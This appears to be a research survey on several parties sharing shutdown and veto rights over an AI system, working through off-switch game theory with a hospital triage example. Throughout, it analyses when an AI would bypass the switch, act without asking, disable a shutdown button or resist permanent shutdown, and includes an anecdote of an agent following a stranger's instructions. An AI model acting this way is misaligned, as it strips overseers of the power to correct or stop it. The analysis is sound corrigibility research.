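# Shutdown and veto rights held by several parties over one AI system

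## What it means for several parties to hold the off switch

Two or more parties share control over an AI system's shutdown when each can halt it alone or when they can halt it only by acting together. The parties are typically the company that develops the system, the organisation that uses it, and a regulator or a state. The subject draws on law, voting theory, and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Researchers have asked for about a decade whether a capable AI would let one person switch it off, but they have written far less about what changes when several people can.

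In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients by urgency. The developer runs the model on its own servers and can stop it from answering. The hospital can disconnect the system from the emergency department's software. A health regulator can order the developer or the hospital to take the system out of use.

The case is hypothetical but close to current practice. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that the institute is putting an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line at all eight of its North Carolina sites. During a pilot, the proportion of calls that went straight to a triage nurse fell by almost two-thirds. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that a US healthcare organisation cut off access to a clinical decision tool after learning that a physician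 had fed it data from over 100 patients' records. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that some health systems now design the kill switch before a tool launches.

A *holder* is any party that can halt the system, alone or together with others. A *principal* is a party on whose behalf the system acts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how AI agents fail, counts the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user among the principals an agent may serve, and warns that their interests may conflict. A party can be one without being the other. The patients in the emergency department are principals but not holders, because they cannot halt the AI. The regulator is a holder because it can order a halt, but it is not a principal, because the AI does not sort patients on the regulator's behalf.

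### Three rules and a default

A rule must set how many holders it takes to stop the system. Under the *any-one-can-halt rule*, the triage AI stops if the developer, the hospital or the regulator says so. Under the *unanimous-halt rule*, it stops only if all three agree. Under a *quorum rule*, written k of n, it stops if at least k of the n holders say so. The first two rules are quorum rules with k = 1 and k = n. If n − k + 1 holders refuse to halt the system, it keeps running, because fewer than k remain to stop it. With three holders and a quorum of two, two refusals keep it running.

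The *default* is what the system does if no holder acts. It either keeps running or stays off until authorised. Most software keeps running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law allocates the power to interrupt machines, describes proposals for AI chips that would do the opposite and stop working unless someone periodically renewed their authorisation.

The default also settles what the word "veto" means. In political science, Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an actor whose agreement is necessary for a change of the status quo. Suppose the triage AI is running and a halt needs all three holders. The hospital then has a veto, and using it keeps the AI on. Now suppose the AI is off and needs all three authorisations to start. The hospital again has a veto, and using it keeps the AI off. Anyone who says that a regulator "should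 have a veto over AI" has therefore said very little until they name the default. (Under the any-one-can-halt rule with the system running, no holder is a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, since nobody's agreement is necessary for a halt. In everyday speech each of them has a veto over its running.)

A holder's failure to respond matters as much as a refusal. Suppose the triage AI runs by default, all three holders want it stopped, and each is unreachable one time in ten, independently of the others. These figures are invented, but working through them shows how much the rules differ.

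| Rule, with three holders | Refusals needed to keep the AI running | Chance that a halt everyone wants fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can halt | 3 | 0.1% |
| Quorum, 2 of 3 | 2 | 2.8% |
| Unanimous halt | 1 | 27.1% |

If the AI instead stays off until all three holders authorise it, 27.1% is the chance that a system they all want does not start. An AI that runs until one holder objects and an AI that starts only when every holder consents behave differently only if a holder fails to respond.

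One design can mix these rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches AI chips under the joint control of several approvers, probably major states or groups of states. All approvers must sign any change to the rules the chips enforce. Each update expires, for example after three months, unless a majority extends it. With five approvers, any one could block a new rule, but three would have to refuse an extension for an existing rule to lapse. For the same kind of chip, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests requiring a supermajority to update the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a setting within a fixed range.

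### Switches, rights and powers

Perez distinguishes the technical means of interrupting a system from the authority to interrupt it, which may rest on law, contract or a firm's own rules. In the hospital example, the developer and the hospital each have a technical switch. Their contract may give the developer a right to suspend the service if the hospital misuses it. Without such a clause, the developer could still cut the connection but might owe damages. The regulator has a legal power but no switch, so it has to order somebody else to act.

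The authority, ability and incentive to stop an AI system often belong to different parties. Perez argues that the party with legal authority may lack the technical means, that the party best placed to see the danger may have neither, and that the party profiting from the system may have no incentive to stop it. In the emergency department, these could be the regulator, a triage nurse and the developer respectively. Someone with no authority can also get a system to stop. Perez recounts a documented case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

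The technical switch is not a single object either. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), there is no actual red button for AI because the strongest systems run across many computers. If the developer stops the model from answering, the hospital's software may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the hospital shuts down its own software, the model remains available to every other customer. The hospital's halt therefore affects one emergency department, while the developer's affects every department that uses the model. This complicates any theory that assumes two holders have identical switches.

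The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a stop button or a similar procedure. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026), this requirement will apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, rather than from August 2026 as originally planned.

An AI system can also be halted to different degrees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers provide a graded series of interventions, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination, and that deployers decide how severe an anomaly must be to trigger each. Three degrees are enough for the hospital. A *pause* hands triage back to the nurses for a night, a *restriction* keeps the AI working on a narrower task, and a *permanent shutdown* retires the system.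 A regulator might, for instance, restrict the AI to adults because Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of triage technology and found little evidence on children.

Each degree of shutdown can have its own rule. Any holder could reasonably be allowed to pause the triage AI for an hour, while retiring it would require two of the three, since a mistaken pause is easy to undo. Even after a pause, patients whom the AI has ranked wrongly stay in the wrong place in the queue until somebody re-sorts them. Casper and colleagues assign the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs.

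### Some vocabulary from game theory

A *payoff* is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for one party. Ashour and El-Banna projected that AI-assisted triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. They based these projections on stated assumptions, not observed clinical outcomes. As an example with made-up weights, suppose the system leads to 25 fewer missed cases and 80 more false alarms. A regulator that considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm gets a payoff of 25 × 10 − 80 = 170 from letting the system run. A crowded hospital that considers it only three times as bad gets 25 × 3 − 80 = −5, and would rather switch the system off. The two can disagree about whether to run the system even if they agree on the facts and both act in good faith.

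*Expected value* is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI fails badly on this hospital's patients, which would have a payoff of −1,000. The expected value of running it is then 0.9 × 170 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 53, compared with zero for halting. Halting is better once the chance of failure passes about 15%.

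A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own. With a single party, this reduces to choosing whatever has the highest expected reward, as *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) points out. With several parties, an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. For example, under the unanimous-halt rule, all three holders may want the triage AI stopped while each expects the other two to stay silent. A lone call to halt would change nothing, so none of them gains by making one. Silence from all three is therefore an equilibrium, and the AI keeps running. Three calls to halt would also be an equilibrium, and a better one for all of them, but the definition doesn't determine which of the two occurs.

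*Private information* is what one party knows and the others do not. The developer may have seen error reports from other hospitals, while the hospital may know that its night staff ignore the AI's rankings. The AI can also be the uninformed party. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models a robot that does not know whether the human it answers to is rational.

A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the developer emails the hospital and the regulator separately about a fault, all three know of it, but it isn't common knowledge if the hospital doesn't know whether the regulator knows. Models of shutdown usually assume some common knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), for example, lets a human and an AI observe different things but assumes that the structure of the game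 is common knowledge.

### The question as Critch and Krueger posed it

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is a research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction and how research might prevent it. Critch and Krueger suggested that for some systems, a shutdown command should perhaps require the consensus of all the stakeholders overseeing the system (the unanimous-halt rule), while for others, every stakeholder should perhaps have the authority to give the command alone (the any-one-can-halt rule). They offered no test for deciding which rule should apply to which systems.

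Critch and Krueger's simplest example of shared control is a program that runs only after several users have entered their passwords. It is off by default and needs every user's authorisation, so one absent user is enough to keep it off. They suggest that sharing control could make a reckless race between two institutes that distrust each other less likely, because each might accept the other's partial control over its own use of a technology. They also warn that stakeholders who doubt the system or disagree about whether it is working may stop their parts of it so often that it becomes useless. And where a society depends heavily on a system, the ability to threaten a shutdown is a form of power that a malicious actor could abuse. They treat that danger as an argument against building any AI whose sudden loss would cause widespread harm.

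Requiring a committee vote can discourage members from proposing a shutdown. A member who suspects that the AI is misaligned may hesitate because the others might vote the proposal down, and the AI might learn of it and make a later shutdown harder. A person who can shut the AI down alone avoids this risk because they don't need to propose it to anyone first.

All of this stated the problem without a formal model or an experiment. Five years later, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) said it was still an open question which authorities are best placed to control an off switch. The switch it discussed could halt AI development as a whole.

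The hospital, like any similar system, raises three questions. The first is how the holders will behave towards the AI and one another. They may use the switch when they should, leave it to somebody else, or threaten to use it to get what they want.

Another question is whether results about one person with one off switch still hold when several parties hold it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Waiting is called *deference*, and an AI is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. The model has only one human, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues believed that their core insight, that an agent should be uncertain about the quality of its own actions, would carry over to settings with many. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026),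 by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, extends the model to several AI agents, which is a different problem from having several parties hold the switch.

The parties also need to know certain things about one another. Before it decides to wait, for example, the hospital may need to know that the regulator can halt the system, has seen the same error reports, and is not waiting for the hospital to act.

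## What has been proved for one person with one button

Most of the theory starts from *The Off-Switch Game*, in which one human is both the only holder of the off switch and the only principal. The AI is considering a single action, such as reordering tonight's triage queue. It moves first and can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, it announces the action, and the human either lets it go ahead or switches the AI off.

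The action is worth U, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero, whoever does it. The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive the same payoff, so the AI wants whatever is good for the human.

Suppose the triage AI estimates a 75% chance that the new order is worth 4 and a 25% chance that it is worth −6, and the doctor on duty knows which value is correct. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. If the AI waits, the doctor approves a good order and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.75 × 4 = 3. The AI does better by waiting, even though it thinks its plan is probably right.

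Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If the human is rational and stops exactly those actions that would do harm, waiting is never worse than the AI's other two moves. It is strictly better if the AI thinks the action might help and might harm. Their measure of the AI's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E stands for expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead. In the example, Δ = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The proof resembles a familiar theorem about information, namely that free information never hurts someone who maximises expected value. Here the information is the human's decision, from which the AI learns whether U is positive.

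Waiting therefore benefits the AI only if the human's judgement determines whether the switch is pressed. If lightning triggers the switch with some fixed probability, waiting gives the AI, on average, only a fraction of what it would have got by acting. An AI that is certain of U also gains nothing by waiting, because it has nothing to learn from the human's decision, and it is willing to wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

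### When the human makes mistakes

If the doctor gives the right answer with probability r, regardless of the stakes, waiting is worth 3r − 1.5(1 − r). This exceeds the 1.5 from acting at once only if r is above two-thirds, so this AI would not consult a doctor who is right 60% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* generalises the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error. To decide, the AI needs only the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's reliability in each case.

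*The Off-Switch Game* has a more specific model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human lets an action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

A human with β = 0 never errs, and one with a very large β chooses almost at random. At β = 1, she allows an action worth −3 about 5% of the time and one worth −0.1 about 48% of the time.

Suppose also that the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that Δ is then the difference between two terms. One is σ² multiplied by the average slope of π, which measures how well the human tells good actions from bad. The other is |μ| multiplied by the probability that she overrules the AI's best guess. They plotted the boundary at which the AI stops waiting, and their error model allows a simple formula for it. The AI waits if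 and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

To see why, suppose μ > 0, so the AI's alternative to waiting is to act. Waiting is at least as good if the actions the human would stop are worth zero or less on average, or E[(1 − π(U)) · U] ≤ 0. The factor 1 − π(U) equals e^(−U/2β) divided by 2cosh(U/2β), and the normal density is proportional to e^(−U²/2σ²) · e^(μU/σ²). The integrand is therefore U · e^(U(μ/σ² − 1/2β)) times a positive function that is symmetric around zero. The integral has the same sign as μ/σ² − 1/(2β), so the condition is μ/σ² ≤ 1/(2β). The case μ < 0 follows by symmetry.

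With σ = 2 and β = 1, the threshold is 4/2 = 2. An AI that expects its action to be worth 1 waits for the human. If it expects 3, it acts without asking, and if it expects −3, it switches itself off. An AI with μ just above 2 bypasses the human even though it estimates a 16% chance that its action will do harm. Doubling the human's error parameter β halves the threshold to 1. Halving the AI's uncertainty σ instead cuts the threshold to 0.5, so an AI will defer less and less as it learns what people want, if people stay as error-prone as before.

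An AI is sometimes right not to defer to the person with the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. A designer could make an AI defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but in their simulations this made the AI less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

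### Private information and faulty beliefs

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops that assumption but still assumes that the human is rational and that both players share the same payoff. In their main example, an AI has code to delete a user's files. The code is for either an old or a new operating system. Only the AI knows which, and only the user knows which system she has. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely.

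| User's system | Payoff from running old-style code | Payoff from running new-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the user learns nothing from being asked. She refuses on the old system, because running the code there would be worth −1 on average, and agrees on the new system, so the overall average payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs old-style code without asking and waits only when the code is new-style, her answers stay the same and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best possible plan therefore has the AI act without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational.

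Giving the user more information or letting the AI send more messages can make the AI wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, but if she sees the full number, the best plan has it wait for only one of the two types of code. If the AI can pass on everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again. With a narrower channel, allowing one more message can change the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting. Although avoiding shutdown can raise the shared payoff, Garber and colleagues do not conclude that it is therefore harmless. The payoff in the model may leave out some of what the human cares about.

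A programming error is worse than missing information. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies an AI that learns what a human values from her instructions. A safe path is worth 1. A risky path is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the AI count the −50 as +54. It then prefers the risky path whatever probability it assigns to each case, so neither information from the human nor an order to shut down changes its choice. The error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the arrangement has a negative expected value whatever she does.

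Hard-coding the AI to obey shutdown orders restores a positive value of 0.9, but only until the AI finds a route where the order can't reach it. Carey wants shutdown to depend on a small module whose code people can verify, rather than on the AI correctly modeling everything that matters. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the off-switch result, since people want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has already gone wrong.

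Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model how the AI forms its beliefs. The human sends the AI a set of her choices, and the AI estimates her preferences from them before deciding whether to wait. They prove that the AI waits for an error-prone human only if it is uncertain about her preferences. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, an AI that kept only its best estimate never waited. If messages also carry a penalty, an AI without uncertainty never waits, even for a rational human. The proofs assume that the AI's starting beliefs are common knowledge, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in real applications.

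*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), by the same three researchers, identifies a further problem. A person with two competing aims may be unable to compare two options. If the AI's designers force her to choose anyway, she may choose differently on different days. The AI will then conclude that she is error-prone and have less reason to defer to her.

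Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls learning from human requests a standard solution to the problem and cites Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) as a challenge to that solution.

### Designs that do not rest on a shared payoff

Payoff design is meant to make an AI accept shutdown even if its other goals are wrong. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong set out the requirements in *Corrigibility* (2015). As Nayebi paraphrases them in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the AI should shut down when asked, have no incentive to prevent the request or to bring about its own shutdown, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

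An early proposal, *utility indifference*, gives the AI the same utility for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. If it expects 10 from running, it also gets 10 for stopping, so it has no reason to fight for either outcome. Carey shows that this balance is fragile, because if the AI can gain an extra 0.1 by taking the button apart and using the components for something else, it will do so. Compensating it for that gain too leaves it exactly indifferent, and then nothing determines what it does. A rule that it should defer whenever it is indifferent would make it defer all the time.

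Thornley proved in 2024 that the difficulty is general. In Thorstad's restatement, an AI can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values running at 10 and being shut down at 4, and that the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 20% if it acts to prevent a press, and 90% if it acts to cause one. The options are worth 7, 8.8 and 4.6 on average, so it acts to prevent a press. If it valued shutdown more than running, it would act to cause one.

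The theorem covers any AI that meets six conditions:

- Its preferences between two options do not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers higher chances of better outcomes.
- It does not mind probability moving between outcomes that it values equally.
- It plans by working backwards from its later choices.
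- It does not care about tampering with the button as such, only about the results.

Thornley's second result, as Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, is that an AI discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. Together, the two results suggest that it is hard for an AI to be both useful and neutral about its button.

Thornley proposes giving the AI no preference between lifespans of different lengths. Between two lifespans of the same length, it still prefers the better one. This differs from utility indifference because a bonus of 0.1 for living longer does not create a preference for the longer life. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to change how long the game lasted. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to choose almost at random between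 game lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each.

Thorstad objects that an agent that picks each game length half the time can lose much of the available reward. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers a hundred, the agent averages 50.5 coins instead of 100. It still gets the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues compare it only with the best an agent could do in a game of the same length. The loss might be acceptable for a triage AI, since the hospital decides how long the system runs. It matters more for an AI whose job includes keeping itself or other equipment working.

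#### Shutdown as the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving the AI the primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of helping people. Goldstein and Robinson made a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025). Carey had pointed out that an AI with a large reward for shutting down would just shut down and be useless. To prevent this, Conitzer puts the button outside an inner sandbox, a restricted computing environment that the AI can escape only with abilities that would worry its developers. An outer sandbox, as strong as the developers can make it, surrounds both the button and the inner sandbox. For example, a single visit to a particular public website could open the inner sandbox, so that an AI that gained unrestricted access to the web would use it to shut itself down.

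Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would then build a dangerous AI, on four assumptions:

- For every dangerous combination of abilities there is a weaker one that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI does escape and presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

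The proof follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Conitzer presents it mainly to show how strong they are. The last assumption is about people rather than AI. A company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on. The AI might also find a destructive way to ensure its shutdown, or shut down only after people have come to depend on it.

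#### Ranked objectives

Nayebi gives the AI five objectives in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. Each has a weight, α₁ to α₅. Waiting scores 1 on the first objective, while acting alone or switching itself off scores −1, so the AI loses 2α₁ by not waiting. The most it could gain in return is 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on its effects and 2Bα₅ on the task, where B is the largest possible task payoff. It therefore always waits if

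α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

With B = 1 and weights of 6, 5 and 1 on the last three objectives, the weight on waiting has to exceed 9.5. Two similar conditions protect the objectives further down.

This AI waits regardless of what each side has observed or how error-prone the human is, which removes the problems that Garber and colleagues found. It would also wait for the toddler. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. With these five objectives, the AI does no harm on average if the human stops every action that she expects to be worse than shutdown and if shutdown itself is not harmful on average. If the AI learns its objectives imperfectly, the probability of a failure in a single round stays below a fixed multiple of the error.

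Benavoli and colleagues explain that a fixed bonus for obeying may not be enough, because a bonus of 10 outweighs one task worth 4 but not three such tasks together. They therefore rank the shutdown instruction strictly above the task, so no amount of work can outweigh it. What counts as obeying has to depend on what the human has said, or the AI would seek shutdown when nobody wanted it. They add that the surroundings must be able to cope with a sudden stop, as a pilot does when the autopilot switches off. In the emergency department, nurses would have to be able to take over triage.

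#### Preserving human power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) have the AI maximise people's power to attain whatever goals they might have, without trying to learn which goals they hold. A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. If success is uncertain, their preferred formula takes the logarithm of the sum of the squared probabilities. They argue that such an AI would accept correction and would also protect itself from harm.

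Those two tendencies can conflict, depending on what the button does. Suppose a person can attain eight goals for certain with the AI's help, which gives her 3 bits of power. A button that destroys the AI adds a ninth goal, getting rid of the AI. But if she presses it by mistake 10% of the time, her chance of attaining each of the other eight falls to 90%, and her power falls to log₂(8 × 0.9² + 1), or about 2.9 bits. The AI does better by disabling the button. Pressing a pause button by mistake only delays her, so having one that works raises her power to nearly log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and the AI leaves it enabled. The numbers are invented and the calculation ignores later periods, but it shows that an AI may accept a pause and still resist permanent shutdown.

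### Whether the difficulty has been overstated

Thorstad argues that these results offer much less support for fears of human extinction than people have thought. Those fears depend on whether an AI would shut down if somebody asked it to stop when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, but Thornley's first theorem describes an AI that nobody has asked to stop. A request gives the AI evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. It also changes what tampering with the button means, because an AI that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent between honouring a request and defying it. Thorstad compares such an AI to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

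Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any set of goals that fits its training. For every set of goals that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct many that do not, so shutdown looks unlikely. Thorstad replies that AI models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either.

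The point about generalisation is persuasive. The argument from requests is weaker, because it relies on the same mechanism as the off-switch game. A request is evidence only to an AI that treats human judgement as a guide to something it values, and Carey's AI with the sign error does not. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the worry could argue that future AI will care little about human wishes, but says they still have to make that case. The argument also doesn't cover ordinary failures, such as a triage AI that resists a pause, which could harm patients without endangering humanity.

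### What each result assumes

Heitzig and Potham model an AI that deals with several people. The other models have a single human or treat the people in charge as one person. When several people hold the switch, an AI that waits must also consider whose judgement the switch will reflect.

| Result or design | Payoffs | Human's rationality | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Off-Switch Game*, rational human | Shared | Never errs | Human knows U; AI has a probability distribution over it |
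| *The Off-Switch Game*, error-prone human | Shared | Errs less when more is at stake | As above, with a normal distribution |
| *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* | Shared | Never errs | Both sides may have private information; the structure of the game is common knowledge |
| Carey | AI's version has a sign error in 10% of cases | Result holds for any human strategy | AI does not know about the error |
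| Benavoli and colleagues, signalling game | Shared | Rational or error-prone | AI learns from the human's choices; its starting beliefs are common knowledge |
| Utility indifference | Shutdown pays what the AI expected from carrying on | No assumption | AI estimates what it would have received |
| Thornley's first theorem | Consistent preferences, with no concern about tampering as such | No assumption | AI predicts how its actions affect the button |
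| No preference between lifespans | AI compares only lives of equal length | No assumption | No assumption about the human |
| Conitzer | Shutdown first, helping people second | Developers stop after a shutdown | Developers foresee every dangerous ability |
| Nayebi | Five ranked objectives | Any human for deference; a vigilant one for net benefit | Both sides may have private information |
| Heitzig and Potham | Human power to attain possible goals | AI has a model of human behaviour, including errors | AI knows how its actions affect people's options, not what they want |

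## Whether an AI still has reason to defer when several people can stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* allows that the one human in its model could, at the extreme, represent all of humanity. That works only if everyone wants the same thing. The developer, the hospital and the regulator may want different things, and if the AI defers to them, whether it is shut down depends on their separate interests and on the rule for combining their presses of the off switch.

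Nobody appears to have published a version of the game with two holders. Agrawal and colleagues leave settings with several principals to future work and expect them to be harder. The two-holder game below and the conclusions drawn from it are therefore original to this report, and the game's numbers are invented.

### A game with two holders

The triage AI is considering a new queue order that affects both the developer and the hospital. Each of them gains 4 from it with probability 0.7 and loses 1 with probability 0.3, independently of the other. Each knows whether it would gain or lose, and presses the switch exactly when it would lose. Holders may also press for strategic reasons, but this example leaves those out. The AI knows only the probabilities, and a halt is worth zero to everyone.

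If only the hospital could stop the AI, acting at once would have an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 and waiting would have an expected value of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the AI would wait.

Now suppose both holders can press and the AI maximises the sum of their payoffs. Both gain with probability 0.49, for a total of 8. One gains and the other loses with probability 0.42, for a total of 3. Both lose with probability 0.09, for a total of −2. Acting is worth 3.92 + 1.26 − 0.18 = 5.0. Under the any-one-can-halt rule, the new order goes ahead only if both gain, so waiting is worth 3.92. Under the unanimous-halt rule, the holders stop it only if both lose, so waiting is worth 3.92 + 1.26 = 5.18.

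| What the AI maximises | Acting at once | Waiting, any one can halt | Waiting, unanimous halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder's payoff | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Sum of two holders' payoffs | 5.0 | 3.92 | 5.18 |
| Payoff of the worse-off of two holders | 1.45 | 1.96 | 1.54 |

Under the any-one-can-halt rule, an AI that maximises the two holders' combined payoff should bypass the switch, even though its goal is sound and neither holder has made a mistake. When one holder presses the switch, the AI learns that this holder loses, which is poor evidence that the two lose on balance. Waiting prevents an average loss of 0.18 but gives up an average gain of 1.26.

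The result doesn't depend on the AI being unusually confident. If each holder gains with probability p, acting is worth 10p − 2 and waiting under the any-one-can-halt rule is worth 8p². Waiting is at least as good only if (4p − 1)(p − 1) ≥ 0, that is, when p is at most 25% or exactly 100%. An AI that thinks each holder has a 50% chance of gaining would therefore act without asking.

The result reverses if the AI instead maximises the payoff of whichever holder does worse. That payoff is 4 if both gain and −1 otherwise, so acting is worth 0.49 × 4 − 0.51 × 1 = 1.45. If any one holder can halt the AI, waiting is worth 0.49 × 4 = 1.96, because any holder who would lose stops the action.

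With three holders and the same probabilities, the AI that maximises the sum expects 7.5 from acting without asking. From waiting, it expects 4.12 if any one holder can halt it, 7.20 if two must agree, and 7.58 under the unanimous-halt rule. Even a majority vote therefore gives this AI a reason not to ask, because two holders who would lose 1 each can stop an action that would gain the third 4. The unanimous-halt rule still favours waiting, but the advantage falls from 0.18 with two holders to 0.08 with three and 0.01 with five. With three or more holders, a delay that reduced the sum by 0.1 would be enough to make the AI act without asking.

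The problem comes more from disagreement among the holders than from their number. If the developer and the hospital always gained or lost together, waiting would be worth 5.6 under either rule and acting would be worth 5.0, as in the game with one human.

### Matching the payoff to the halting rule

Let V be the value of an action according to the AI's own objective, with a halt worth zero. Waiting and acting lead to different results only in the cases that the holders halt, so waiting gains −V in each of those cases. Waiting and switching off lead to different results only in the cases that go ahead, where waiting gains V. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative, whatever the AI believes, if and only if two things hold:

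- The rule never halts an action that the AI's objective values above zero.
- The rule never lets through an action that the AI's objective values below zero.

If the first condition fails for some combination of holders' payoffs, an AI that thinks this combination likely enough will act without asking. If the second fails, an AI may switch itself off instead of waiting. For example, suppose each holder gains with probability 0.3 and the AI maximises the worse-off holder's payoff under the unanimous-halt rule. Waiting is then worth 0.09 × 4 − 0.42 × 1 = −0.06, so the AI does better by switching itself off.

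A quorum of k, where k holders must agree to halt the AI, fits an AI that maximises the kth-lowest payoff among the holders, because at least k holders lose exactly when that payoff is negative. If any one holder can halt the AI, the rule fits an AI that maximises the worst-off holder's payoff. With three holders, a quorum of two fits an AI that maximises the middle payoff. A rule that requires unanimity to halt fits an AI that maximises only the best-off holder's payoff, and few people would want to build such an AI.

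In general, no quorum rule halts exactly the actions whose gains and losses add up to less than zero. The unanimous-halt rule worked in the example only because a gain of 4 outweighs a loss of 1. If a loss were 6, one loser would outweigh one winner, and the any-one-can-halt rule would work instead. When gains and losses vary from one action to the next, counting presses isn't enough to tell whether the total is positive, because a press shows that a holder loses but not how much.

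A developer could train its AI to maximise the total benefit to everyone involved, while its contract with the hospital lets either party stop the system. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they give the AI a reason to get around the contract.

Even when the holders have identical interests, their mistakes affect whether the AI should defer to them. In the earlier example of a doctor who sometimes errs, the AI would consult her only if she was right more than two-thirds of the time. Suppose there are two equally reliable doctors who make independent errors. If either can halt the AI, each must be right at least 73% of the time, because either could halt a good plan by mistake. If both must agree to halt it, 59% is enough. For an AI whose best guess is that it should switch itself off, letting either doctor halt it lowers the reliability required, and requiring both to agree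 raises it.

Benavoli and colleagues describe a person with competing aims. Two rights holders who disagree resemble that person, except that each holder may be quite sure of what they want.

### How other shutdown designs fare

Utility indifference gives an AI that is shut down the utility it would have expected from carrying on. When several parties can shut it down, that expectation has to include the chance that another party stops it later. Suppose the triage AI values an uninterrupted month at 10 and a month that the regulator cuts short at 4, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the regulator will cut it short. Carrying on is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. If the designers forgot about the regulator and set the value of a shutdown by the developer at 10, the AI gains 2.4 by getting the developer to shut it down.

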